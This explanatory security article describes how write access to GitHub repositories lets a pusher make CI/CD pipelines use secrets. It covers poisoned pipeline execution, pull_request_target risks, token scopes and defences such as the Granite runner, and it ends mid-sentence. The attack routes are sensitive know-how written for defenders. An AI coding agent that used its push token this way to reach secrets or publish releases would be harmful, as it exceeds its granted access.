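# Repository write access as a route to CI/CD secrets and release publishing

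## Repositories, pipelines and the credentials they hold

Write access to a code repository is permission to change the files that a software project keeps there. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, many repositories also contain instructions for an automated system that builds, tests and publishes the project. Programmers call this system a pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). It often holds passwords and keys that most of the project's developers never see. Because the pipeline takes its instructions from the repository, someone who can change the code can often use those keys. In a March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub (2026) described a year of attacks on the automation itself as well as on the software it builds. Over the same period, developers have been giving write access to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code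 and run commands with credentials they have been given.

### Git and GitHub's roles

Git, the version control program that GitHub is built on, records a project's history as a chain of commits. A commit is a snapshot of the project's files at one moment, with an author, a message and a link to the commit before it. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long string of letters and digits computed from its contents, so changing a commit changes its hash.

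A branch is a name for the newest commit in a line of work, and the name moves forward as developers add commits. Most projects treat one branch, usually "main", as the accepted version and try out changes on others. A tag is also a name for a commit, typically a version number such as v1.4.0. People expect a tag to stay on the same commit, but unless the project forbids it, anyone with write access can move the tag, so it can refer to different code on different days.

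Developers work on copies of the repository on their own machines. A push uploads new commits from such a copy to GitHub and creates or moves the branches and tags that point to them. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. GitHub displays the differences, colleagues comment, and somebody with sufficient rights merges the change or rejects it. A fork is a copy of a whole repository under a different account. Its owner can push to it without any rights over the original, so strangers can contribute by pushing to their own fork and opening a pull request from there.

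What a user may do in a repository depends on their role. For repositories that belong to an organisation (a shared account for a company or project), GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. Triage and maintain are intermediate steps, so read, write and admin are enough to show the pattern.

| Action | Read | Write | Admin |
|---|---|---|---|
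| Open a pull request from a fork | yes | yes | yes |
| Push commits | no | yes | yes |
| Merge a pull request | no | yes | yes |
| Create, edit and run workflows (pipeline definitions) | no | yes | yes |
| Create, replace and delete the pipeline's stored secrets | no | yes | yes |
| Create releases and publish packages on GitHub | no | yes | yes |
| Set the rules that protect branches | no | no | yes |
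| Manage deploy keys (credentials tied to one repository) | no | no | yes |

GitHub's write role already covers much more than code. It includes managing secrets, although GitHub announced in its March roadmap that it would restrict this to administrators and a dedicated custom role. Managing a secret does not include reading it. GitHub's settings pages never display a secret's value to anyone after it is stored, so no role formally grants permission to read it, but the pipeline can still use it.

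Programs also push to repositories, using a token instead of a person's password. A write token is any credential that grants write access, whatever its type.

### One workflow, from push to finished run

GitHub Actions, GitHub's own pipeline service, dates from November 2019. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million workflows in over 49,200 public repositories. Each workflow defines one pipeline in a text file in the repository's .github/workflows directory. The file is written in YAML, a format of indented names and values. The file below is a shortened example from Ma and colleagues, with a secret added.

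```yaml
name: CI
on: push
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: ./configure && make && make check
      - uses: codecov/codecov-action@v4
        with:
          token: ${{ secrets.CODECOV_TOKEN }}
```

The first line is only a label. The `on` line sets the trigger, the event that starts a run, which here is a push. The `jobs` section contains one job, "build". Its `runs-on` line selects the runner, the machine that does the work. Here the runner is a Linux virtual machine that GitHub starts for the job and discards afterwards. A project can also supply its own machine, called a self-hosted runner.

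The three steps run in order. A step that begins with `uses` calls an action, a reusable piece of pipeline code that usually sits in someone else's repository. The first step uses an action from GitHub to copy the project's files onto the runner, and "v4" is a tag in that action's repository. The second step runs shell commands that compile and test the program. The commands are short because the details are in build files, which are also in the project's repository. The last step uploads the results with an action from Codecov, a company that reports how much of a program its tests exercise. Codecov requires proof of who is uploading, so the expression in double braces tells GitHub to fill in the value of the secret named CODECOV_TOKEN.

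*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes what happens after a developer pushes code. GitHub sends each job to a runner, along with the credentials and context it needs. The runner checks out the code, fetches the actions and other dependencies, and runs the steps. It reports logs and a status to GitHub. It may also write results to the repository if its permissions allow, and it can publish what it has built to outside registries, the public catalogues from which other people install software.

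Usually no person approves any of this before it starts. One recent exception is that, since July 2026, GitHub has held runs it identifies as potentially malicious in public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them in a logged-in web session (GitHub, 2026).

All the steps of a job run on the same machine. GitHub presents this as a convenience, since one step can build a program and the next can test it. A file or credential that one step leaves behind is also available to later steps.

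### Why a pipeline holds credentials

A pipeline that only runs tests needs very little access, but later jobs need credentials. A job that deploys a new version of a website has to log in to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. One that publishes a package has to prove to a registry that it acts for the project, and one that changes files in a second repository needs a credential for that repository. Runs can start when nobody is there to type a password, so somebody has to arrange access in advance. For clouds, GitHub's *OpenID Connect* explains that projects have usually stored a password or token with GitHub, and the workflow presents it to the provider on every run.

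A secret is a credential that GitHub stores in this way and passes to jobs. It can belong to one repository or to an organisation, which can make it available to all its repositories, only the private ones, or a chosen list. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read only the secrets it explicitly includes, as the example does with CODECOV_TOKEN. This keeps secrets from jobs that don't need them, but it is less effective against people with write access, because they can edit workflows. GitHub also redacts secret values in run logs, but it does not guarantee this, because a job can transform a value into a form that the filter misses.

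Secrets can also belong to an environment, a named deployment target such as "production". GitHub gives these secrets only to jobs that use the environment and have passed its rules. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* lists the main rules, which can require approval from particular people or teams, impose a delay, or admit only certain branches.

Two other credentials do not have to be stored. GitHub creates the first, GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of every job, and the job can use it only on its own repository. The job can fetch code with the token, for instance, and push changes if the token has write permission. The token expires when the job ends, and lasts at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. It used to have read and write permission by default. GitHub (2023) judged that too permissive and made read-only the default for new enterprises and for new organisations outside an enterprise,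 but did not change the setting for existing ones. An older project may therefore still give every job a token with write permission, unless someone has changed the setting or the workflow requests fewer permissions.

The other is the OIDC token, named after OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming an identity from one service to another. The token is a short-lived statement, signed by GitHub, of which repository, workflow and branch a job belongs to. In one of GitHub's examples, the token's subject is "repo:my-org/my-repo:ref:refs/heads/main", which identifies the main branch of a particular repository. The job sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and issues temporary access if the statement meets conditions set by the account's owner. GitHub therefore stores no long-lived password that a thief could copy. However, the token only tells the provider where the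 job came from, not whether its code is malicious.

### Permission and authority

Neither the table of roles nor the list of secrets shows what a person with write access can bring about. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on how programs can cooperate safely, uses an old computer security distinction between permission and authority. Permission is a direct right to use an object, while authority is the ability to cause effects, whether directly or through others.

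In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a system file and Bob does not. But Bob has permission to talk to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, although no list of permissions connects him to it. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour, so a change in either could remove it.

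Suppose now that Bob must never be able to reach some object. Looking at the current permissions is easy but unsafe, because it overlooks every indirect route. The set that matters is Bob's eventual authority, EA, and nobody can calculate that exactly in general, since it depends on what all the programs in between will do. Miller's answer is to work with larger sets that certainly contain it:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

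TA is the bound from topology alone. It follows every chain of permissions and assumes that each program along the way will pass on whatever it can. If the object is missing from TA, Bob cannot reach it by any route within the system's rules, but TA is so large that a check based on it would reject many harmless arrangements. BA also accounts for how some of the programs are known to behave, so it gives fewer false alarms and is still safe. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these notions, which the thesis had left informal.

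BA analysis suits a repository rather well, because the workflow files and GitHub's documentation describe how a pipeline behaves. The analysis produces an estimate of a credential's effective authority, which is everything its holder can bring about, including through systems that act on what the holder pushes. Miller also points out that permission is relative to the platform whose rules one is reading. GitHub's rules may show that a developer can push to a repository, and the cloud provider's rules may show that a pipeline can replace a website, but neither set alone shows that the developer can replace the website.

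The distinction between permission and authority matters for the usual advice to give every program the least privilege it needs. Miller finds it unclear whether "privilege" here means permission or authority, and the two can differ greatly. *Paradigm Regained*, an earlier paper by Miller and Shapiro, uses Solitaire to show how far an ordinary program's authority can exceed its needs. The game only needs to draw in its window and perhaps save its state, but on a normal desktop it runs with all of its user's authority. It could search the user's email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

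Someone can also exercise authority they were never meant to have by going through an intermediary that holds it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, the program that translates users' code into runnable form, had permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

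Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who started it and the licence. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone added the licence. The programmers tried letting a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users could then pass the compiler only files they already had the right to change.

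A pipeline that runs whatever arrives in a push is a deputy of this kind, because it carries out the pusher's instructions with the project's credentials. Someone without permission to use the cloud key or the publishing token can therefore push instructions that make the pipeline use them.

A coding agent that can push code is in the same position as a person with push access. The token that lets it push may also give it a route to CI/CD secrets and release publishing.

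## How a push makes the pipeline run new code

GitHub's *Workflows* describes how GitHub chooses which workflows to run, and which version of each, when an event such as a push occurs. Every event comes with a commit and the name of a branch or tag. GitHub looks in that commit's `.github/workflows` directory and runs the files whose `on` line matches the event, using the versions in that commit.

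For a push, that commit is the newest one the developer has uploaded. Suppose a developer creates a branch called "try-something", changes the commands in the example workflow with the Codecov step, and pushes the branch. GitHub runs the changed commands, not the ones on main. If the developer added a new workflow file, GitHub would run that too. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* confirms that a push can run workflows that nobody has merged into the default branch, which is usually main. So a person who can push a branch supplies both the code and the instructions for what the pipeline does with it.

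This is useful in ordinary work. A developer who renames a build script has to update the workflow at the same time, and wants to test the two together before merging. If GitHub always used the workflow on main, the branch would fail its tests until somebody merged it, and workflow mistakes would show up only on main.

Many projects protect main by forbidding direct pushes and requiring a colleague to approve each pull request. These rules control what gets into main, but the run starts as soon as the new branch arrives on GitHub, before anyone has opened a pull request. The code may therefore have already run by the time a reviewer rejects it. Some workflows are limited to pushes on main, but that limit is set in the workflow file, so the pusher can delete it on their own branch. Protecting main helps more when a project also uses an environment to restrict its secrets to that branch.

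GitHub (2026) announced new controls on workflow runs in June. One reason it gave was that an attacker with access to a repository could modify the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run. Administrators can now set policies on who may start workflows and which events may trigger them, and GitHub checks these policies before each run. Without such a policy, everyone with write access can still trigger workflows.

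### Changing the workflow, or changing what it calls

Security specialists call this attack poisoned pipeline execution. It is the fourth entry in the 2022 list of the top ten CI/CD security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, also lists it as *Poisoned Pipeline Execution*.

*Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* (2023), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the conditions for this attack. The attacker needs enough permission on the repository to trigger the pipeline, and the run must start without approval or review. The files the attacker can change must determine which commands run, either directly or through other files. The machine running those commands must also have access to something that isn't public, such as secrets or an internal network. On a GitHub repository with default settings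 and a pipeline that uses secrets, anyone with write access normally meets all of these conditions.

In the direct form, the attacker changes the pipeline definition, which on GitHub means editing or adding a workflow. This gives the most control, because the workflow file determines which secrets the job requests, which runner it uses, and what permissions its GITHUB_TOKEN has. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, any user with write access can get this token by creating or modifying a workflow, and can raise its permissions if necessary. The read-only default for GITHUB_TOKEN therefore does little to stop someone who can push workflow files.

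In the indirect form, the attacker changes something the workflow definition uses, not the definition itself. One step of the example workflow runs the project's configure script and then make, a build program that reads its commands from a file called Makefile. Both files are in the repository, so a developer can change what the job does by editing the Makefile, without touching .github/workflows.

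Plenty of other files work the same way:

- **Tests.** A test is itself a program. For projects in the Go language, for example, the standard test command runs code from files whose names end in "_test.go", so whoever can edit those files can make the pipeline run commands.
- **Linters and security scanners.** These tools check code for mistakes. They often read a configuration file from the repository, and Palo Alto Networks notes that many such files can make the tool load and run code from elsewhere.
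- **Package installation.** Installing a project's dependencies can run scripts that come with the packages. GitHub, which owns the JavaScript package registry npm, has turned these scripts off by default in version 12 of the npm tool, though projects can approve particular ones.
- **Local actions.** A workflow can call an action kept in the same repository, and the action's code is then one more file that a push can change.

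Some commands can run code from the repository without making that obvious. Terraform, which sets up cloud infrastructure from a written description, has a "plan" command that only previews changes, so projects often run it on unreviewed code. But that code can name plugins for Terraform to use, and those plugins can run their own commands. Palo Alto Networks also found that projects commonly give the preview the same cloud credentials as the later command that makes the changes, although the preview needs only read access.

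In the indirect form, the attacker can use only what the existing workflow provides. An altered test can't add a secret to a job that never requested it. GitHub clears secrets from the runner's memory if the workflow doesn't refer to them, but says that a determined attacker can take GITHUB_TOKEN and any secret the workflow does refer to. In the example, only the last step receives CODECOV_TOKEN, but someone who changes the Makefile controls an earlier step on the same machine, which may be enough to get the token.

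This makes it hard to prevent the indirect form by guarding particular files. A project could list every script and configuration file that its workflows call, but each of those may call others, and Palo Alto Networks considers even making the first list a daunting task. GitHub bars some tokens from changing workflow files, but anyone holding one of those tokens can still use the indirect form.

### Which events run whose workflow

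Someone with write access can cause other events besides a push. The table below compares the main ones in a public repository, mostly from GitHub's list of events, along with two that outsiders can cause. "Yes" in the last column means that the job can use the repository and organisation secrets its workflow names. Access to an environment's secrets also depends on that environment's rules.

| Event | Who can set it off | Which workflow file runs | Secrets |
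|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch (`push`) | Anyone with write access | The one in the pushed commit | Yes |
| Push of a tag (`push`) | Anyone with write access | The one in the tagged commit | Yes |
| Pull request from a branch in the same repository (`pull_request`) | Anyone with write access | The one in a trial merge of the branch into its target | Yes |
| Manual start (`workflow_dispatch`) | Anyone with write access | The one on the branch or tag chosen for the run | Yes |
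| Publication of a release (`release`) | Anyone with write access | The one in the commit that the release's tag points to | Yes |
| Pull request from a fork (`pull_request`) | Anyone with a GitHub account, sometimes after approval | The one in a trial merge that includes the fork's changes | No, and GITHUB_TOKEN can only read |
| Pull request from a fork (`pull_request_target`) | Anyone with a GitHub account, if the project allows this trigger | The one on the default branch | Yes |

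In many projects, a new version tag starts a workflow. A tag can point to any commit, including one that no reviewer has seen. GitHub takes the workflow from the tagged commit, so rules that cover only the main branch don't affect the workflow.

For a pull request, GitHub creates a trial merge, a temporary commit that combines the branch with its target, so that the tests run on the code the project would have after the merge. The trial merge includes any changes the branch makes to workflow files. If the branch conflicts with its target, GitHub doesn't run these workflows until the developer resolves the conflict.

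A workflow can be started manually only if its file already exists on the default branch. Whoever starts it chooses a branch or tag, and GitHub uses the version of the file found there, so someone could push an altered version to their own branch and start that one.

Some events, including scheduled runs, new issues and comments on issues, always use the workflow from the default branch. For these, protecting main works as people expect, because nobody can change the workflow without getting the change into main. But this does little to limit a person with write access, who can use a push instead.

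Unlike with other write tokens, GitHub doesn't start a new run when a job pushes a commit using GITHUB_TOKEN. This prevents workflows from triggering each other endlessly. If a job opens a pull request with the token, the resulting runs wait for approval from a user with write access. A job can still use the token to start a workflow through `workflow_dispatch` or `repository_dispatch`, a similar event meant for outside programs.

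### The boundary around forks

Someone with no rights over a public project can also get its pipeline to run their code by changing the workflows in a fork and opening a pull request from it. For the `pull_request` event, GitHub runs the workflow from the trial merge, which includes those changes.

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how the platform limits this risk. The job gets a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no other secrets. A maintainer may also have to approve the run, which keeps strangers from using the machines for their own purposes.

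Now suppose a colleague with write access pushes the same commit to a branch in the original repository and opens a pull request from there. The event, workflow and code are the same, and only the branch's repository is different. But now the job can use the project's secrets, and GITHUB_TOKEN can have write permission. GitHub allows this because somebody had permission to push the branch, whether or not anyone has read the code.

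GitHub makes an exception for Dependabot, its program for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. Dependabot works on branches in the original repository, but GitHub treats its pull requests as if they came from a fork. This is a sensible precaution because each update brings in outside code that the project's developers may never have read.

The boundary is weaker if a project uses a self-hosted runner, because withholding secrets doesn't remove what is already on the machine. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns that such runners usually have access to internal networks and may store credentials, and advises against using them with public repositories.

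### pull_request_target

The fork rules block some harmless automation, such as workflows that label incoming pull requests or comment on them, because these need a token that can write. GitHub provides the `pull_request_target` trigger for such cases. It responds to the same activity as `pull_request`, but the job gets the repository's own GITHUB_TOKEN and access to its secrets. To limit the risk, GitHub takes the workflow from the default branch, and the usual checkout step copies that branch too. The fork's code runs only if the workflow fetches and runs it.

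Many projects do this. A maintainer might want to test pull requests from forks, but the tests need a password for a private package registry. The `pull_request` trigger provides no secrets in this case, so the maintainer switches to `pull_request_target` and configures the checkout step to fetch the contributor's version. Copying the files is harmless, but the next step usually builds or tests them, which runs a stranger's Makefile or test script on a machine that has the project's credentials.

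This is the indirect form of poisoned pipeline execution, but the attacker can start without write access. GitHub calls it a "pwn request". An attacker who obtains a write token can do whatever an insider with that token could, as happened after an attack on the Java bug-finding tool SpotBugs in late 2024.

GitHub's security researchers were warning about the pattern by 2021, but GitHub left the behaviour of the `pull_request_target` trigger largely unchanged until December 2025. Before then, the workflow came from the branch the pull request proposed to merge into. A project could fix a dangerous workflow on main and remain exposed, because an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch that still had the earlier version. The workflow now always comes from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

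In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which blocks a `pull_request_target` workflow from fetching a fork's pull request code. It also blocks this in a `workflow_run` workflow, which starts after another workflow, if a pull request triggered the first one. A project that needs the old behaviour can restore it with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

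Updated releases of the older supported versions also reject these checkouts, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. Projects that refer to the action by a general tag such as v4 get the update automatically, because GitHub moves the tag. Projects that pin the action to an exact commit must upgrade it themselves. Pinning protects a project from malicious changes to someone else's action, but here it also delays a security fix.

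The new default prevents the most common mistake but not others. A workflow can still download the contributor's code with a Git command and run it. The refusal also doesn't apply to workflows triggered by a comment, which can have secrets too. Some projects use these so that a maintainer can approve a test run by commenting on a pull request. OWASP points out that the contributor may change the pull request between the comment and the run, so the pipeline tests code the maintainer never saw. To prevent this, it recommends that the maintainer approve a specific commit by its hash.

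GitHub has also limited how a compromised `pull_request_target` job can affect other jobs. Workflows can share a cache of downloaded or prebuilt files to save time on later runs. An attacker who controlled a `pull_request_target` job could put altered files in the cache, and a release workflow might later run them with more valuable credentials. Since June 2026, `pull_request_target` jobs can read the default branch's cache but, by default, cannot write to it.

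The broadest change is a policy that blocks `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories but not private ones. GitHub postponed the policy's start by a month, to December 2, 2026 (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Projects can explicitly allow the trigger, including for particular workflows only.

All of these measures are aimed at outsiders. GitHub exempted same-repository pull requests from the checkout change. Including them would have achieved little, because the people who open them can already reach the secrets with an ordinary push.

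### GitLab CI and Jenkins

GitLab's pipeline service, GitLab CI, works much like GitHub's. The definition is a file in the repository named .gitlab-ci.yml, and a push normally runs the version in the pushed commit, so the direct route exists there too. The main difference is how projects can limit which pipelines receive their credentials. GitLab stores credentials as variables, and if a project marks a variable as protected, only pipelines on protected branches and tags receive it. A GitHub project has to put the secret in an environment to get a similar effect. GitLab can also take the pipeline definition from a different repository, which closes the direct route to anyone who can't write to that repository.

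Jenkins, an open-source program that organisations run on their own servers, gives administrators more choice over where the pipeline definition comes from. The definition, called a Jenkinsfile, can sit in the repository, and in a common setup Jenkins fetches it from each branch along with the code. Palo Alto Networks shows how an attacker could then edit the Jenkinsfile to load a cloud credential that the administrator had made available to every pipeline on the server, or to move the job to a machine with more access. An administrator can prevent these edits by keeping the definition in Jenkins itself or by always taking it from a protected branch. But in another Palo Alto Networks example, Jenkins uses the trusted Jenkinsfile from main, loads the cloud credentials, and then runs a Makefile that the attacker has changed. This kind of attack can work on any system that builds unreviewed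 code with credentials within reach. Whether an attacker can also edit the pipeline definition depends on where the system reads it from, and for a push GitHub reads it from the pushed commit.

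## What each kind of token lets its holder push

Developers and programs push to GitHub with credentials, and a credential can allow less than its owner's role does. For example, a developer who can write to twenty repositories might give a script a token that works in only one of them and expires in a month. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do whatever the user who made it can do, except what its settings exclude.

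A classic personal access token (PAT) grants access through broad scopes. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, as well as managing collaborators and webhooks (automatic messages to outside services). A fine-grained PAT works only on one owner's repositories, or a selection of them, and has dozens of separate permissions. Pushing requires the "Contents" permission. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but people still use classic ones for some ordinary tasks that fine-grained tokens don't support, such as contributing to public projects they aren't members of or working across two organisations.

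Logging in from a command-line program creates an OAuth token, which uses the same scopes as a classic PAT. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, requires at least the `repo`, `read:org` and `gist` scopes (GitHub, *gh auth login*), and users cannot remove them (GitHub, *gh auth refresh*). A developer who logs in to open a single pull request therefore leaves on the machine a token that can push to every repository they can write to. `gh` keeps the token in the system's credential store, or in a plain text file if it can't use one.

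GitHub Apps are programs with their own identity on GitHub. An owner installs an app on some or all of their repositories, and the app requests installation tokens limited to those repositories and to the permissions the owner accepted.

SSH keys have no scopes or permissions to set. The user keeps a private key on their own machine and gives GitHub the matching public key. A deploy key is an SSH key attached to one repository instead of a person, and its owner chooses only whether it can write. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys*, a deploy key with write access can do what an organisation member with admin access can, though SSH only allows Git operations such as fetching and pushing.

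| Credential | Repositories it reaches | Lifetime | Can it change workflow files? | Do its pushes start new runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic PAT | All that its user can access | Until deleted, unless the user sets an expiry date | Only with the `workflow` scope | Yes |
| Fine-grained PAT | One owner's, or a chosen few of them | Up to a year, or no expiry | Only with the "Workflows" permission | Yes |
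| OAuth token from a command-line login | All that its user can access | Until revoked | Only with the `workflow` scope | Yes |
| GitHub App installation token | Those where an owner has installed the app | One hour | Only with the "Workflows" permission | Yes |
| User's SSH key | All that its user can access | Until deleted | Apparently yes | Yes |
| Deploy key with write access | One | Until deleted | Apparently yes | Yes |
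| GITHUB_TOKEN | The one that contains the workflow | Until the job ends | No | No, with a few exceptions |

GitHub also removes PATs, OAuth tokens and users' SSH keys that nobody has used for a year.

### How long access lasts

The lifetimes above come from GitHub's reference list of credentials. A short lifetime protects less if the token can be used to create a longer-lived credential. An installation token expires after an hour, but if it has the "Administration" permission, it can add a deploy key to the repository. GitHub does not delete that key even if the owner later uninstalls the app. SSH keys created with a fine-grained PAT also continue to work after an organisation revokes the PAT.

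An app needs a private key to request its tokens. Anyone who copies that key can keep requesting new tokens, so the one-hour expiry limits a thief only if they have a token but not the key.

Organisation owners can view and revoke individual fine-grained personal access tokens (PATs), but they cannot directly view members' classic PATs. Anyone who finds a leaked PAT can have it revoked by sending its value to GitHub, without logging in. Nobody can revoke a GITHUB_TOKEN manually. GitHub suggests disabling Actions on the repository during an incident, which stops GitHub from issuing new tokens there. Large companies can also revoke many users' credentials at once in an emergency, but this leaves deploy keys and installation tokens working.

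### The separate permission for workflow files

A token that can push ordinary code still needs the `workflow` scope, or the "Workflows" permission, to add or change a workflow file in `.github/workflows`. GitHub introduced the permission for apps in April 2020 (GitHub, 2020). If a push contains a workflow change and the token lacks this access, GitHub rejects the whole push.

GitHub restricts which tokens can push workflow files because a workflow file can expose a GITHUB_TOKEN whose scopes differ from those of the token that pushed it. Suppose a project's owner allows a translation company's app to update text files, but only to add new translations. If the app could also add a workflow, it could request the project's secrets and a GITHUB_TOKEN that can publish packages.

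The one exception is that a token without the scope can commit a workflow file if a file with the same path and contents already exists on another branch of the repository. Without this exception, a program that updates a feature branch from main would fail whenever a colleague had changed a workflow on main.

Creating a release can also create a tag, and GitHub runs workflows from the tagged commit, so releases needed a separate rule. Since November 2023, GitHub has required the workflow permission to create a release through its API if the release targets a commit that changes a workflow file and no existing branch or tag points to that commit (GitHub, 2023).

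The restriction is narrow. In *GitHub OAuth scope issue preventing writes to workflow files in Zapier integration*, a user of the automation service Zapier reports that Zapier's token could write to the repository's main folder and other parts of .github, but not to .github/workflows. *Unable to push GitHub Actions workflows from a Databricks repository* (Khalique, 2025) describes the same behaviour with a GitHub App from the data-processing company Databricks.

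GitHub's documentation is less clear about whether the rule applies to SSH keys. It describes scopes as limits on OAuth tokens, and an SSH key has no scopes to check. In *Can I edit the main.workflow github-actions file locally?*, a thread on GitHub's forum, baruchiro asked about a refused push, and one reply suggested using SSH or personal credentials instead of an app's OAuth token. An old forum reply is weak evidence, but it fits how the rule works. For deploy keys, GitHub's comparison with an admin also suggests that the rule doesn't apply to them. A project should therefore not rely on this rule to keep a program away from its workflows if the program pushes with an SSH key.

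### What the restriction prevents

The workflow described earlier runs `make` and then uploads test results with CODECOV_TOKEN. Someone with a fine-grained PAT that lets them write this repository's contents but not its workflows can't add a job that requests the project's other secrets. They also can't move the job to a different runner, raise the permissions of its GITHUB_TOKEN, or remove a line that limits a workflow to the main branch. These limits matter a lot when a repository's only workflow on push runs tests with no secrets and a read-only token.

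In the example repository, though, the indirect route still works. GitHub accepts a push that changes only the Makefile because the workflow file is unchanged. It also accepts changes to local actions, which projects often keep in .github/actions, next to the protected directory.

Old branches are another gap. Suppose a project removed a risky workflow from main, but it is still on a forgotten branch and runs on every push. Someone with a token that lacks the workflow permission can push an altered build script to that branch, and the old workflow will run it.

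The same goes for workflows that start when someone creates a version tag. The holder can commit a modified build script without changing the workflow file, then tag the commit. If the release workflow has no other protection, it builds a release from unreviewed code.

So the permission limits what an attacker can request from the pipeline, but how much this helps depends on what the existing workflows already request.

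The separate workflow permission also helps only when people leave it off their tokens, and there are reasons to include it. Khalique advises Databricks users to switch to a PAT with the `workflow` scope, which lasts longer than an app's one-hour token and, if it is a classic PAT, reaches every repository its user can access. GitHub's documentation includes ready-made settings for common fine-grained tokens, and the one for updating code and opening pull requests has the "Workflows" permission switched on. A note tells users to remove the permission if they don't need it, but someone in a hurry may well leave it on.

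### What GITHUB_TOKEN can do by default

Each job's GITHUB_TOKEN is also an installation token, for an app that GitHub installs on the repository when someone enables Actions. It therefore follows the rules for apps, but no setting can give it the "Workflows" permission. In *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, stefanbuck reports granting GITHUB_TOKEN write access to contents and actions in an attempt to replace a stored PAT. GitHub still refused the push because it contained a workflow file.

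The token's other permissions can be extensive. Until 2021, it could read and write almost everything in its repository, except in runs for pull requests from forks. GitHub (2021) then introduced a `permissions` setting for workflows, along with a choice of two defaults for workflows that don't use it, either write access to everything or read-only access to the repository's contents. Write access remained the standard choice until February 2023, when GitHub switched to read-only, including for new repositories in personal accounts.

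New repositories inherit their organisation's setting, so a repository created this year can start with a write token if its organisation predates the switch and nobody has updated the default. New organisations in an enterprise, GitHub's grouping for large companies, inherit the enterprise's setting.

A workflow can override the default by listing permissions, and any it leaves out are set to none. Palo Alto Networks examined 2,000 of the most popular public projects that used GitHub Actions and found that 80% didn't specify permissions in their workflows. Of these, 86% gave some workflow more access than its actions needed. Of the projects that did specify permissions, 36% gave too much. The study counted 13 kinds of permission and there are now at least 16, so its figures are some years old, but GitHub never changed the default for projects that had the old one.

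The default GITHUB_TOKEN permissions matter most when someone can push ordinary files but not workflow files. If they change a test script that an existing job runs, the script may be able to use that job's GITHUB_TOKEN. A token meant only for code changes can then give its holder access to one that also publishes packages or closes security alerts.

### Why its pushes usually start no runs

To prevent endless loops, GitHub doesn't start workflows for most events that a job causes with GITHUB_TOKEN, including pushes. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a job that labels new issues. The label starts any workflow that responds to labels if the job uses a PAT, but not if it uses GITHUB_TOKEN.

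The exceptions are `workflow_dispatch`, `repository_dispatch` and some pull request events. Dispatch events are explicit requests, so they are unlikely to cause a loop by accident. When a job opens, reopens or adds commits to a pull request, GitHub creates runs that wait for approval. Labelling, editing or closing a pull request does not start a run.

The pull request exception is recent. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* for Enterprise Server 3.20, the edition companies host themselves, lists only the dispatch events as exceptions.

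The rule guards against accidents and is weaker against deliberate attacks. A malicious step with write access could push a changed build script to a branch and then use `workflow_dispatch` to run an existing workflow there, if that workflow allows manual starts and the token has the necessary permissions. It could also leave the commit in place until a developer next pushes to the branch, and that run will include the changed script.

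Projects often want automated commits to start workflow runs so that the commits get tested. GitHub suggests using a PAT or an installation token for this, with the PAT or the app's private key stored as a secret. Pushes with a deploy key also start workflows, according to *Concepts guidelines*, part of the documentation for create-pull-request, a popular action that opens pull requests. *Concepts guidelines* recommends a deploy key as arguably safer than a PAT with the `repo` scope, because the key works in only one repository. With any of these options, the project adds a credential that outlasts the job, so a thief who gets it from the pipeline can keep using it.

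### Permissions for individual steps

All the steps in a job share one GITHUB_TOKEN with one set of permissions. Suppose a job checks the formatting of documents in a pull request. One action lists the changed files, which requires permission to read pull requests, and another posts comments, which requires permission to write to them. Because they share a token, the first action gets write permission too. Someone who takes over that action can use it to approve a pull request. The developer could put each action in its own job, but jobs don't share files automatically, so this makes the workflow more complicated.

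In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu present a modified version of GitHub's self-hosted runner that enforces permissions for each step. It works as follows:

1. When a job arrives, the runner gives the real GITHUB_TOKEN to a separate program called the controller, which runs in its own container.
2. Before each step, the controller creates a random substitute token that is valid only during that step. The step receives this wherever it would normally receive GITHUB_TOKEN, so developers don't have to change their workflows.
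3. When the step contacts GitHub, its request goes through the controller, which works out what permission the request needs.
4. If the step's policy includes that permission, the controller puts in the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses and records the attempt in the log.

A step could try to avoid the controller and contact GitHub directly, but GitHub doesn't recognise the substitute token.

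The policy is a mapping:

(W, J, C, j) → P

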